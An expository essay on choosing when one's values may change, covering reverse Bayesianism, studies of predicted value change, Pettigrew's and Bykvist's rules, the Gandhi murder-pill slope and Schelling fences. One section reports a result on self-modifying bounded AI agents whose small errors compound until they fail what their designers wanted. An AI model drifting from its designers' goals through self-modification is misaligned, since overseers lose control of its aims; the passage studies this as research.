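The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, called reverse Bayesianism. It requires the agent to keep the ratios between her old probabilities. If she gave A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, and now gives 0.1 to a newly discovered possibility C, then A falls to 0.54 and B to 0.36, which keeps their ratio at three to two. The rule doesn't determine how much probability she should give C, and it sometimes looks wrong. In a counterexample from Steele and Stefánsson, someone sees his partner secretly visiting his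 best friend and suspects an affair. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for him. This should make an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, so the old ratio should change.

An agent can also prepare by adding a catch-all outcome, "something I haven't thought of", to her list. This prevents her from treating the list as complete and reserves some probability for later discoveries. It can also show how much her decision depends on them. Suppose the outcomes she can foresee average 5 if she keeps her present life and 7 if she changes it. She puts the chance of an unforeseen outcome at 2% if she stays and 20% if she changes. Let x be the average value of unforeseen outcomes, and assume it is the same in both cases. Changing is better when

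0.8 × 7 + 0.2x > 0.98 × 5 + 0.02x

which means that x has to be above about −3.9. She can then ask whether surprises are likely to be that bad on average. If both options carried the same chance of surprises, the catch-all would cancel out of the comparison.

But she can't work out x from the catch-all. It may contain both a disaster and a new kind of happiness, and she can't weigh them without describing them. Evidence bears on it only weakly, because nobody can calculate how likely an observation would be if "something else" were true. If her values may also change, some of the surprises may be new things to care about. Even someone who described the outcome to her in detail might not be able to explain why she would value it.

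### How well people predict their own values

Many transformative choices would be less mysterious if people could predict their future values accurately, but the best-known evidence suggests that they expect too little change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They recruited most participants through the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about four-fifths of those in the main studies were women.

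In the study of values, participants rated how important ten values, such as security and success, were to them. Half then rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and half as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared predictions with the memories of people a decade older. For example, they compared how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds remembered changing since 30. They did the same for personality and for preferences such as favourite food and best friend. In the table, a negative coefficient means that people predicted less change than older people remembered.

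| What people rated | Participants | Standardized effect of predicting rather than remembering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7,519 | −0.14 |
| Core values | 2,717 | −0.46 |
| Preferences | 7,130 | −0.19 |

The effect was largest for values. It shrank with age but was still −0.34 in the oldest group. In a smaller study of 170 people, participants said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago in the coming week.

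Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, objected that the study by Quoidbach and colleagues relied on memories of change, which might be exaggerated. The researchers had partly checked this for personality, using a separate survey that tested 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the Americans' actual change scored 0.52. In the French sample, remembered change scored 0.51 and predicted change scored 0.65. The researchers had no such check for values.

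The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a more serious objection, which Berreby reports. Someone with a 20% chance of changing each of five preferences should expect one change, and the chance of at least one is about 67%. But if she has to say "same" or "different" for each preference, her best answer is "same" all five times. She appears to predict no change although she has made no mistake. The objection also applies to ratings. If she thinks her concern for security is equally likely to rise or fall by two points, her best single prediction is her present rating. One follow-up study avoids this problem by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they expected to change. They too expected less change than older people remembered, but the question was not specifically about values.

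In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) surveyed 155 students twice, a year apart, and 203 graduating students twice, four months apart. Across measures of personality, values and quiz performance, participants again predicted less change than they later remembered, though the difference was small (0.18 standard deviations). They underestimated measured change by much more (0.72). Part of that larger gap may be noise, because people give somewhat different answers to the same questions months apart even if they haven't changed.

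Participants overestimated their improvement by 0.22 standard deviations. In the first survey, those whose personality scores fell had predicted a rise of 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, but their scores dropped by 12.3. Those whose scores rose had predicted a rise of 7.7 and gained 13.1. Noise would produce some of this pattern, since people who happen to score unusually high the first time tend to score lower the second, but it would not explain why the group as a whole was too optimistic. The participants were young and the intervals short, so the results provide little evidence about what happens to a 50-year-old over a decade.

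Few studies have followed people through transformative experiences, partly because, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, researchers can't easily produce such experiences in a laboratory. Experiments with psychedelic drugs are an exception. Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), which found that people predict their feelings about transformative events no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This counts against Paul's view that transformative experiences are especially hard to anticipate. But people with serious illnesses consistently rate their own well-being higher than healthy people do when imagining being ill. The ratings alone don't show whether the healthy people imagined the illness incorrectly or the patients came to value different things.

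Even moderately underestimating the chance that one's values will change can reverse a decision. In the earlier example of an agent who could wait for information, waiting was better only if the chance that her values would change in the meantime was below two-thirds. If she puts that chance at 60% when it is 70%, she will wait, although by her present values she should choose at once.

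## Whether present or future values should decide

Even if an emigrant knew exactly how her values would change, she could judge the move by the values she has now, by those she will have when she lives with the result, or by giving some weight to her values at every stage of her life. Philosophers have defended all three rules, but each gives a bad answer in at least one case.

### Counting only present values

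In arguing for replacing values, MacIntosh assumed that a rational choice serves the values the agent holds when choosing. In *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, MacIntosh (2001) defends this assumption against Thomas Nagel, who thought it made imprudence rational. Nagel pointed out that, on this assumption, someone may expect to want something later and yet have no reason now to prepare for it. She may even have reason to start something she expects to want to undo.

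In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines that Erik can pay his pension scheme an extra £50 this month for a trip to a theme park full of violent rides when he is ninety. He loves such rides now but expects to have lost the taste for them by then. If he now wants to go on them at ninety, the present-values rule implies that he should pay, even though he would be miserable there.

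Most people in Erik's place care now about whether they will enjoy their old age, so the rule gives the sensible answer for them. It weighs future values by how much the agent cares about them now. Nagel objects that, under this rule, a person who gives future values no weight has made no mistake.

MacIntosh replies that requiring more prudence would disrespect the reasons people have now, and that their later selves can act on the reasons they have then. He adds that a rational agent's early and late values can conflict only in limited ways, because she gives up a value only when doing so doesn't hinder what she wanted. This argument applies to a leader who becomes vengeful to deter an attack, but much less to Erik, whose tastes will change because he gets older. An ideally rational man might still love roller coasters at ninety, but Erik has to plan for the tastes he will actually have.

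### Counting the values of whoever lives with the result

The older Erik is the one who has to go on the rides, which is a good reason to let his values decide. The philosopher Krister Bykvist has developed a careful version of this idea. *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist 2006) describes someone who will prefer being single if she marries and prefer being married if she doesn't. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) adds a philosopher who can teach at Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he leads. In both cases, which life the person prefers depends on which one they have already chosen.

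Bykvist asks instead how much a person would favour each life while leading it. The ratings below come from one of his examples, with marriage added as an illustration. A positive number means she favours the life, a negative number means she dislikes it, and zero means she is indifferent.

| What she does | Her rating of single life | Her rating of married life |
|---|---|---|
| Stays single | 0 | −2 |
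| Marries | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist concludes that marriage is better for her, even though she ranks single life higher in both rows. He compares 0 with 6, because she would be indifferent to her life if she stayed single and glad of it if she married.

On this view, what she would think of a life she wasn't leading doesn't matter. Suppose she would rate both lives at −20 if she stayed single and at 20 if she married. Counting all four ratings equally would make the two lives tie, even though she would hate being single and love being married.

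Bykvist also considers whether a person's possible selves would agree if they were all fully informed. Some would, because many people want to be married only if they will go on wanting it. But someone with an ideal such as honesty wants his future self to live up to it even if that self no longer cares about it.

Ideals also limit how far Bykvist's theory can guide a choice. The theory is about which life is better for a person, but an agent may be trying to achieve something else. Kavka's leader wants to prevent deaths, so whether she would be contented as a vengeful person is irrelevant to her choice. She can accept Bykvist's whole account of well-being and still choose by her ideals.

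A more damaging objection is that counting only later values favors adopting values that are easily satisfied. Pettigrew calls a version of this the Stoic objection. Suppose an activist could make her society less oppressive, and would then rate life in it at 5. She could also leave it as it is and spend time among people who would lead her to admire it. She now rates life in the unreformed society at 2, but would then rate it at 12. If only later values count, she should learn to admire the oppressive society, even if she is certain that her reforms would succeed.

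Bykvist could exclude some such cases, since he assumes that the attitudes in his model are rational, autonomous and authentic. But later approval can mislead even when nothing is wrong with the values behind it. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceives now a very high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she can conceive safely. If she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not exchange it for any other. She can truthfully say "I'll be glad I did it", but this is a terrible reason not to wait. In later work on nudges, Pettigrew discusses the same problem for governments that judge a policy by whether people approve of it afterwards, since the policy may have changed those people's values.

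### Parfit's Russian nobleman

Parfit's best-known example of conflict between earlier and later values involves a young Russian count in the nineteenth century. He is a socialist who will inherit vast estates when his father dies, and he wants to give the land to the peasants who farm it. He signs a document that will transfer the land to them and that only his wife can cancel. He has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, so he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. By the time his father dies, he has lost his own ideals and asks her to cancel the document.

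If the values of the person who lives with the result should decide, the young man was wrong to sign. Parfit thinks the young man's wife should keep her promise to him. This is puzzling, because someone who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. Parfit argues that the older man is, in an ethically important sense, not the person to whom she made the promise.

The present-values rule supports the young man's decision to sign, but it equally supports the older man's attempt to get the document cancelled, since that is what he now wants. It therefore can't settle what his wife owes to either of them.

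The example is probably persuasive partly because readers sympathize with the young man's cause. Suppose he had despised the peasants, signed a document that ruled out any gift to them, and made his wife promise to ignore him if he ever softened. If he later did soften, few people would want her to enforce the document. So the original story shows that later values should not always prevail, but it does not show that earlier values have authority because they came first.

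### Pettigrew's weighted average

Phillip Bricker asked in *Prudence* (1980) how we can judge someone's whole life prudent when that person's idea of the good keeps changing. Pettigrew answers by treating a person as a group made up of their past, present and future selves. The present self makes decisions for the whole group.

The present self may use its own beliefs, because every member of the group wants accurate beliefs and these are its best attempt at them. But the other members could complain if it used only its own utilities. So it takes each possible history of its life and averages the utilities it has at different times in that history. Then it averages over the histories by their probabilities. The value of an act a is

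V(a) = Σₛ Pₐ(s) Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ Uₛ,ᵢ(a)

Here Pₐ(s) is the present probability of history s if the agent does a. Uₛ,ᵢ(a) is how highly the self at time i in that history rates doing a and living in the resulting world. The weights αₛ,ᵢ sum to 1 in each history.

Pettigrew argues for averaging on the grounds that a joint rating should be no further from each member's rating than necessary. Suppose three friends rate the cinema at 3, 8 and 6 and darts at 6, 9 and 3. A joint rating of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts is needlessly far from all three friends' ratings, because raising the darts rating to 4 would bring it closer to each of them. Pettigrew proves that any joint rating that is not a weighted average can likewise be moved closer to every member's, provided one measures closeness by straight-line distance. The proof doesn't favour any particular set of weights.

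The result may depend on how finely the agent describes the outcomes. In Pettigrew's example, someone deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie will always rate being her parent at 2 and not adopting at 1. Pettigrew separates raising an introvert from raising an extrovert, which the later selves rate very differently, and calculates that adopting is worth 0. He recommends describing outcomes in enough detail to specify everything any of the selves will ever care about. But his calculation treats introvert and extrovert as equally likely even in histories where the parent has become certain which Sophie is. If the probabilities match the parent's certainty, adopting is worth 2 on both descriptions. The level of detail can still change the result when the weights differ between histories, as Pettigrew allows, so his advice remains useful.

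### A worked example

Suppose an agent now rates staying as it is at 60 and changing at 40. If it changed, it would rate staying at 20 and changing at 90. Let w be the weight given to the present self's ratings and 1 − w the weight given to the future self's.

One way to apply the weights is to count the present self and the changed self whichever option the agent takes:

Staying: 60w + 20(1 − w) = 20 + 40w

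Changing: 40w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 50w

Changing wins when 90 − 50w is greater than 20 + 40w, which means that w has to be below 7/9.

But if the agent stays, the changed self will never exist. The agent's future self will keep its present values and still rate staying at 60. If only selves who will exist count, staying is worth 60w + 60(1 − w), which is 60 for any w. Changing is then worth more than staying only if 90 − 50w is greater than 60, which means w is below 3/5.

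| Weight of the present self | Staying, if both selves always count | Staying, if only selves who will exist count | Changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 60 | 65 |
| 0.7 | 48 | 60 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 52 | 60 | 50 |

The two methods disagree when the weight is 0.7. The difference comes entirely from the changed self's low rating of staying, which counts against staying even though the changed self would never exist if the agent stayed. Bykvist's argument about lives that people never lead is a good reason to leave this rating out. If the changed self would know something that the agent doesn't, its rating of 20 would be evidence that staying is worse than the agent thinks. But the agent should then lower its own rating of 60 rather than averaging the two.

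Pettigrew's formula also gives 3/5, because it averages only the selves within each history. His main example has the same structure. Aneri can become a conservation officer, which she would always rate at 5, or a police officer, which she rates at 3 now but would rate at 10 once the job had made her value conformity more. If she gives her past selves no weight, she should join the police when her present self's weight is below 5/7.

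Applying Bykvist's own rule would mean comparing only 60 with 90, which favours changing. But he devised it for people whose attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, and he leaves conflicts between attitudes held at different times to a separate theory.

### Putting two selves on one scale

These calculations assume that a rating of 60 means the same before and after the change. But an agent's choices between gambles leave the zero and unit of its utility scale arbitrary, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Suppose the changed self's ratings are 30 points too high, so that its 20 and 90 should be −10 and 60. If both selves always count, the correction lowers both options equally and the threshold remains 7/9. If only selves who will exist count, staying is still worth 60, but changing is now worth 40w + 60(1 − w), which is never more than 60. Counting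 only selves who will exist, the more plausible method, therefore requires a common zero as well as a common unit.

Pettigrew considers several ways to compare utilities between different selves. The economist John Harsanyi proposed asking someone whether she would rather be one person in one situation or another person in another. She would have to imagine being in both positions accurately, which Paul thinks people often can't do with their own future selves. Another method sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. But then someone could raise his utility for lemon ice cream just by thinking of worse tortures.

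A third idea is to look for things whose value has not changed. Aneri may enjoy chocolate ice cream as much after joining the police as she did before. But a full description of the outcome includes the job she has while eating it, and she now values that job differently.

In Pettigrew's own method, which he calls matching intervals, a person compares the change in her rating of one outcome with the gap between her old ratings of two outcomes. Suppose she used to rate emigrating at 40 and winning a prize at 90. If she judges that her liking for emigrating has since grown by exactly the gap between them, she now rates it at 90. Two such judgments about different outcomes fix both the zero and the unit of her new scale. This seems reasonable to ask of someone who remembers her old values well. But she can make the comparison only after her values have changed, and she needs the answer before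 then.

### What sets the weights

Pettigrew finds few rational requirements on how much each self should count. Equal weights would be the simplest choice, but people who had to use them might feel alienated from their own decisions. Equal weights also bring back the Stoic objection. Suppose the activist has one past, one present and one future self. All three rate reforming her society at 5. The first two rate adapting at 2 and the last rates it at 12, for an average of about 5.3. With equal weights, she should therefore adapt, as she should whenever her future self would rate adapting above 11.

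Following Parfit, Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who are more closely connected to the present one. Selves can be connected by shared memories and beliefs, by shared values, or by one self benefiting from another's sacrifices. Distant selves usually count for less because they share fewer memories and beliefs with the present self. Even past selves can deserve weight if the present self benefits from their sacrifices.

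The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide anything by what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew answers with the example of Blandine, who spent years practising and studying to become a musician, but two weeks ago came to care far more about physics. She can study physics at university only because of that earlier work. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to what the past selves who did the work wanted, just as a student might consider what her late grandmother hoped for after years of sacrifice on her behalf. He is less impressed by a case that Brandt attributes to Parfit and James Griffin, in which a lifelong atheist wants a priest on his deathbed. Pettigrew suspects that the man is only tempted and still has his old values, in which case his present values already give him reason not to send for one.

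Shared values matter most for the Stoic objection. If a self counts for less the further its values are from the present ones, the activist's contented future self may have too little weight to justify adapting. Pettigrew applies the same idea to Fernando, who has a problem like the Russian count's. Fernando can make a binding decision now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he expects to want to keep the money for his children when he retires. With fixed weights, the older Fernando's preference would decide the matter if it were strong enough. If weight falls with distance, a stronger preference also reduces his weight, because it moves his values further from his present ones.

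Pettigrew gives no formula for how fast the future self's weight should fall as its distance from the present self grows, and the rate makes a large difference. In the worked example, changing is worth 40 plus the future self's weight times the gap between its rating and 40. If, for simplicity, that gap alone measures the distance between the selves, and doubling it halves the weight, then changing is worth the same however enthusiastic the future self would be. If the weight falls faster, greater enthusiasm makes changing less attractive. That may be right for someone who would come to admire oppression, but it is odd for someone who would come to love her child more than she expects.

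Weighting by closeness also gives a future self less influence the more its values conflict with the present self's. In hard cases, the weighted rule may therefore recommend much the same choice as the present-values rule. The two rules also converge if the present self may set the weights by whatever connections it cares about. Pettigrew limits this freedom with something like a moral duty. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a 2021 essay for the blog Open for Debate, he argues that people must give some weight to their future selves, as they would to other people, because present decisions affect those selves. On this view, the younger Erik has a reason to consider his older self even if he doesn't care about him.

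### The theory of chosen preferences

Economists have used a similar average to describe how people choose their values. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model someone who repeatedly chooses both what to do and which worldview to hold next. She can't bind her later self, who will do whatever the new worldview favours. If her present worldview is α, she scores a candidate worldview β that would lead her to do x as

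(1 − λ)U(β, x) + λU(α, x)

The first part is how good x would seem from the new worldview, and the second is how good it seems from the present one. People with a high λ give their present worldview more weight, which Bernheim and colleagues call low "mindset flexibility".

In the worked example, the agent would change under the changed worldview, so that worldview scores 90(1 − λ) + 40λ. Keeping the present worldview scores 60. The agent therefore adopts the new one when λ is below 3/5, the same threshold as when only selves who will exist count. In both calculations, the changed self's opinion of staying is irrelevant because the changed self would not stay. If λ is 0, people would adopt whichever worldview gives the highest rating to the choices it leads to, which is the danger described in the Stoic objection. But λ is a trait that people have in this theory, so the theory provides no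 standard for how flexible they ought to be.

A person in this model can also mix worldviews. Bernheim and colleagues conjectured that people with low flexibility would eventually settle on a single pure one. Liu (2026), in *Persistent Mixed Worldviews in the Theory of Chosen Preferences*, proves that this is false. In Liu's simplest example, two worldviews disagree about two actions and agree about a third. For illustration, suppose they are a devotion to art and a devotion to money:

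| Worldview | Painting full time | Banking | A dull job with free evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Money | −3 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who is equally devoted to both rates painting and banking at −1 each, so she takes the dull job. If she devoted herself entirely to art, she would paint and rate her life at 1, but her present mixed outlook rates that life at −1. Converting therefore scores (1 − λ) − λ, or 1 − 2λ, while staying as she is scores 0. If λ is below 1/2, she adopts one of the pure worldviews after one period. If it is above 1/2, she keeps the dull job forever, and the weight she gives to art stays between a quarter and three-quarters, even though converting carries no penalty and she would never want to convert back. Liu proves a similar result for any number of worldviews.

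The compromise can last forever only because both worldviews rate the dull job exactly the same. Liu shows that if the model has a stable solution, and each available action has one pure worldview that rates it higher than all the others do, the person always ends up close to a pure worldview. Comparing ratings across worldviews raises the same problem of scales that Pettigrew faced, since adding a constant to one worldview's ratings would break the tie and could change which worldview she adopts. If the ratings of the dull job differ only slightly, her values will eventually be close to a painter's or a banker's. But the smaller the difference, the more likely she is to keep the job for any given number of years, even while the balance of her values shifts.

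## Series of small changes in values

Bykvist and Pettigrew mostly consider a single choice between staying the same and changing. An agent may instead face a long series of small changes and judge each one by values that the earlier changes have altered. It can then accept every step towards a result it would have refused at the start.

### Gandhi and the pills

The blogger erratio (2010), in *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness*, imagines a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to Gandhi and leave his other values alone. Gandhi, who is committed to harming nobody, refuses it because he doesn't want his future self to do things he now objects to. erratio asks whether anything could persuade him, and whether it would be ethical to force the pill on him if only he could kill a researcher who was about to complete a disastrous AI. By MacIntosh's argument, Gandhi should take the pill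 willingly if it would prevent enough harm, unless he cares even more about staying peaceful. One commenter similarly says that a depressed man who refuses a cure because he thinks it would delude him can be persuaded only if he has competing values, such as concern for his family.

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander divides the murder pill into small doses. Gandhi would refuse the full pill even for $1 million, but he is offered $1 million to take one that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He would still behave almost exactly as before and could give the money to charity, perhaps saving some lives, so he accepts and then gets the same offer again.

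Alexander supposes that the original Gandhi would, on reflection, choose to stop after five pills, because at 95% of his old reluctance he can still be sure of acting as a pacifist. But the 95% Gandhi decides about the sixth pill, and he cares slightly less about pacifism. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor who is 5% more murderous, but no more than that, the first goes down to 95%, the next to 90%, and so on. As a commenter points out, each pill must strictly remove one percentage point. After twenty such stages and 100 pills, Gandhi has $100 million and no reluctance to kill. (If each pill removed 1% of whatever reluctance was left, 100 pills would leave him with about 37%.)

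To see what drives the slide, suppose that every Gandhi values taking n more pills, in millions of dollars, at

n − n²/10

The first term is the money, and the second is how much he minds becoming less peaceful than he is now. Taking five pills is worth 2.5 to him, more than taking any other number. Taking ten is worth nothing, and taking all 100 is worth −900. Yet each of the twenty successive Gandhis expects to gain 2.5 from his own five pills.

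This happens only because each Gandhi measures the loss from his own level of reluctance. If they all measured it from the original Gandhi's level, a sixth pill would bring in 1 but increase the loss by 1.1, from 2.5 to 3.6, so Gandhi would stop at five. Even if the 95% Gandhi minded that increase 5% less, he would count it as 1.045, which is still more than 1, and refuse. Slightly weakening his concern is therefore not enough for the slide to continue, and the pills must also change the level he measures from.

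### Three ways to plan

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) shows that someone who makes the best possible plan for their future spending generally won't keep to it, even if nothing unexpected happens. The people in Strotz's model care less about a pleasure the further off it is, so their preference between two dates may change as the dates approach. Strotz proves that they will keep to their plans only if they discount the future at a constant rate, so that each extra year of delay reduces a pleasure's weight by the same proportion.

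*The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) discusses a widely used model in which people apply an extra discount to everything that isn't immediate. Suppose someone halves the value of any later reward, and can have either 6 tomorrow or 10 the day after. Today she compares 3 with 5 and plans to wait. Tomorrow the smaller reward will be immediate, so she will compare 6 with 5 and take it. Her values change because time passes, and Gandhi's change because he takes pills, but in both cases a later self will choose by different values. Gul and Pesendorfer describe Strotz's agent as having a separate utility function for each period.

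A naive planner ignores this. He makes the plan that looks best now, assumes he will follow it, and makes a new one when he doesn't. Strotz calls such a person a "spendthrift". A naive Gandhi plans to take five pills and stop, then makes the same plan again at 95%, and eventually takes all 100. Many people may plan like this, since Quoidbach and colleagues found that people expect their values to change less than older people remember theirs changing.

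A sophisticated planner predicts what his later selves will do and chooses, in Strotz's words, "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". He reasons backwards from the last choice. If one pill is left, Gandhi gains 0.9 by taking it, so he will. If two are left, he knows that taking one means taking both, which is worth 1.6, so he takes them. By the same reasoning, he takes all the pills if up to nine are left, and nine are worth 0.9. With ten left, taking one would lead him to take all ten for no gain, so he stops (assuming he takes a pill only if he gains by it). With eleven left, he can safely take one, because he knows he will stop at ten. The pattern repeats, and he stops whenever the number left is a multiple of ten.

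A sophisticated Gandhi who starts with 100 pills therefore takes none. If the seller had only 95, he would take five and stop exactly where he wanted to. With 99, he would take nine.

The third planner can bind his later selves, as Ulysses did. He takes five pills and makes sure that he can't take a sixth.

| How Gandhi plans | Pills on offer | Pills he takes | Result by his original values ($ millions) |
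|---|---|---|---|
| Naively | 100 | 100 | −900 |
| By reasoning backwards | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| By reasoning backwards | 95 | 5 | 2.5 |
| By binding his later selves | 100 | 5 | 2.5 |

Gandhi avoids disaster by looking ahead, but how much he gains depends on how many pills the seller has, which has nothing to do with Gandhi's values. If the supply never ran out, he would have no last choice to reason back from.

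Political institutions can be stable for a similar reason. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) models groups whose decisions determine who will hold power later. In the model, an arrangement may last because the alternatives that powerful groups would prefer are unstable, and people may resist a beneficial change because of the further changes it would bring. Similarly, a Gandhi with 90 pills left would like to take five more, but doesn't because he knows he would then take another five.

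### When a fence holds

Alexander suggests that Gandhi could "fence off" part of the slope at a Schelling point, which he uses to mean an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust his own oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend and ask the friend to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The 95% Gandhi will want to move the fence to 90%, so he needs his own reason to leave it where it is.

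The possessions give Gandhi a reason not to cross the fence if he values them more than what he would gain by crossing. In the model he would gain 2.5, so the possessions have to be worth more than that to him after the first five pills. They should be things he will still value as much by then, such as a house rather than letters from other pacifists. The friend also has to carry out the threat, and Gandhi can rely on that more easily while he is still too peaceful to intimidate the friend.

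An oath with no penalty can also hold, depending on what Gandhi expects to happen if he breaks it. Alexander gives the example of playing a computer game on the evening before work. At midnight another ten minutes always seem worth it, and at 12:10 they will seem worth it again. But if midnight is the only limit he could really keep to, he has to choose between stopping now and probably playing all night. Suppose the 95% Gandhi thinks there is a chance p that he will never stop if he breaks his oath. By his own values, five more pills would be worth 2.5, but all 95 would be worth −807.5. He should keep his oath if

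p > 2.5 / 810

or about 0.3%.

So a fence can restrain a later self who no longer agrees about where to stop, as long as he still dreads the bottom of the slope. He also has to doubt that he could stop anywhere else. If an oath to stop at 90% seemed equally reliable, he would break the first oath and swear the second. A fence therefore works best at a point with no similar point nearby, so midnight is a better limit than 12:10, and "no pills" may be a better rule than "five pills". Fear of the bottom doesn't restrain someone who is nearly there, since a Gandhi with nine pills left would gain 0.9 by taking them all.

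One commenter on Alexander's essay suggests that Gandhi should treat all the steps as a single choice, because deciding to take the first amounts to deciding to take them all. Another replies that the first step merely causes the later ones. If so, a sophisticated planner already accounts for this and needs no special theory of choice.

People whose values stay the same can also move by small steps to an outcome they would reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back. He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up. Yet at the highest settings he would be in excruciating pain, which he would not accept even for a great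 fortune.

All the self-torturer's later selves hate pain as much as the first one did, so they have the same reason to stop. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that people can let one act stand for many others. The self-torturer might refuse the next setting because he sees it as a symbol of all the later ones, or he might just resolve to stop at a certain setting. Gandhi's later selves, by contrast, support his oath less and less, and the last of them sees nothing to regret.

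### How small mistakes can grow

Gandhi's slide starts because somebody offers him money, whereas *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines how far an artificial agent could decline through its own small mistakes. At each step, the agent acts, gets between 0 and 1 unit of utility, and chooses its next policy, the rule it will use to make its next choice. It discounts utility by a factor γ < 1 for each step of delay, so the most discounted utility it can get from any step onwards is 1/(1 − γ).

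Tětek and colleagues distinguish imperfect optimization from imperfect knowledge. An imperfect optimizer may make choices whose expected discounted utility is up to ε below the best available. An agent with imperfect knowledge always chooses what it judges best, but its utility function, its beliefs or its discount factor is slightly wrong.

Suppose an imperfect optimizer chooses a series of policies that will leave it δ units short of the best it could do from step t onwards. Seen from the first step, that future loss counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ. The agent's first choice can cost it at most ε, so γᵗ⁻¹δ can't be more than ε. The expected loss at step t is therefore at most

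min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

The first term grows exponentially with t, until the agent has lost everything it could still have gained.

For example, let γ be 0.9, so the agent can get at most 10 units, and let ε be 0.1. The last column of the table is for a perfect optimizer whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step.

| Step | Largest loss for an imperfect optimizer | Largest loss with a slightly wrong utility function |
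|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 11 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 21 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 31 | 2.36 | 0.20 |
| 41 | 6.77 | 0.20 |
| 45 | 10.00 | 0.20 |

Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that comes close to this limit. Each of its policies selects the next one, and they all act perfectly up to a certain step and get nothing afterwards. With these numbers, the agent could act perfectly for 44 steps and then get nothing forever. Valued from the first step, everything after step 44 is worth less than 0.1, so the agent is within its margin of error.

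The loss can grow exponentially only if the agent optimizes imperfectly, discounts the future and can modify itself. If it couldn't modify itself and its policy was always within ε of the best, it would never be more than ε short at any step. The limit rises very slowly when γ is very close to 1, and faster with heavier discounting. The proof also assumes that the agent neither likes nor dislikes self-modification itself, and that modifying itself has no direct effect on the world. In the worst case, the agent can make any change to itself, runs indefinitely and is never corrected.

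Imperfect knowledge has a different effect because a perfect optimizer never chooses a successor that would do worse by its own standards. If its utility function is wrong by up to ε per step, it can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ) from any step onwards, however long it has been running. Tětek and colleagues find similar constant limits for mistaken beliefs and for a discount factor that is too low. Self-modification doesn't increase any of these losses, but they can still be substantial. With γ at 0.9, an optimizer whose beliefs are off by 1% at each step can lose up to about 1.65 of the 10 units.

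The whole decline loses at most ε of value, as measured by the agent's discounted values at the start, so it very nearly passes the current-values test. This is acceptable if the agent's designers really care that little about the distant future. But if they made it discount only because the long term is hard to calculate, the agent may eventually fail at what they wanted. Tětek and colleagues prove only what could happen in the worst case and don't claim that a typical agent would decline this way. They add that an agent might not benefit from knowing about its own errors, because its reasoning about them would be subject to the same errors.

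### What a way back is worth

Strotz thinks people would bind themselves more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities. Because they are uncertain, they also give things up to keep their options open. The most useful option for someone considering a change of values may be the option to undo it.

Suppose Clare is thinking of joining a religious order. By her present values, that life is equally likely to be 4 units better or 6 units worse than the one she has. If she had to join for life, her expected result would be ½ × 4 − ½ × 6 = −1, so she should not join. If she could first try it for a year without losing anything, and was sure to leave if the life proved worse by her present values, her expected result would be ½ × 4 = 2, so the right to leave would be worth 3 units.

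But Clare will decide whether to leave after a year in the order. Let h be the chance that she leaves if her old values favour it. Her expected result, by her present values, is then

½ × 4 − ½ × 6 × (1 − h) = 3h − 1

so she should join only if h is above one-third. If the year is certain to make her want to stay, the right to leave is worth nothing to her now, even if the door is never locked. Gul and Pesendorfer's theory gives the same answer, since removing an option that the later self wouldn't take leaves the value of a situation unchanged. They contrast this with the economist David Kreps's theory of flexibility, in which having two options can be better than having either one alone. Clare's right to leave has this kind of value only to the extent that she might use it.

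The final Gandhi would probably decline an antidote, just as the original refused the murder pill, because each would make his future self act against his present values. The 95% Gandhi might still take it, particularly if he could keep the money, so an antidote is more useful early in the series. An agent that can't rely on its changed self to reverse a change could let somebody else decide, or choose a change that wears off on its own.

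Even a change that wears off may have lasting effects. A commenter on erratio's post summarizes Greg Egan's short story "Axiomatic", in which a robber shoots a pacifist's girlfriend. The pacifist wants to kill the robber but opposes killing, so he buys an illegal drug that makes him think people don't matter. The drug's effect is temporary, but by the end of the story he intends to get a permanent version.

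### Restoring an agent that has gathered memories

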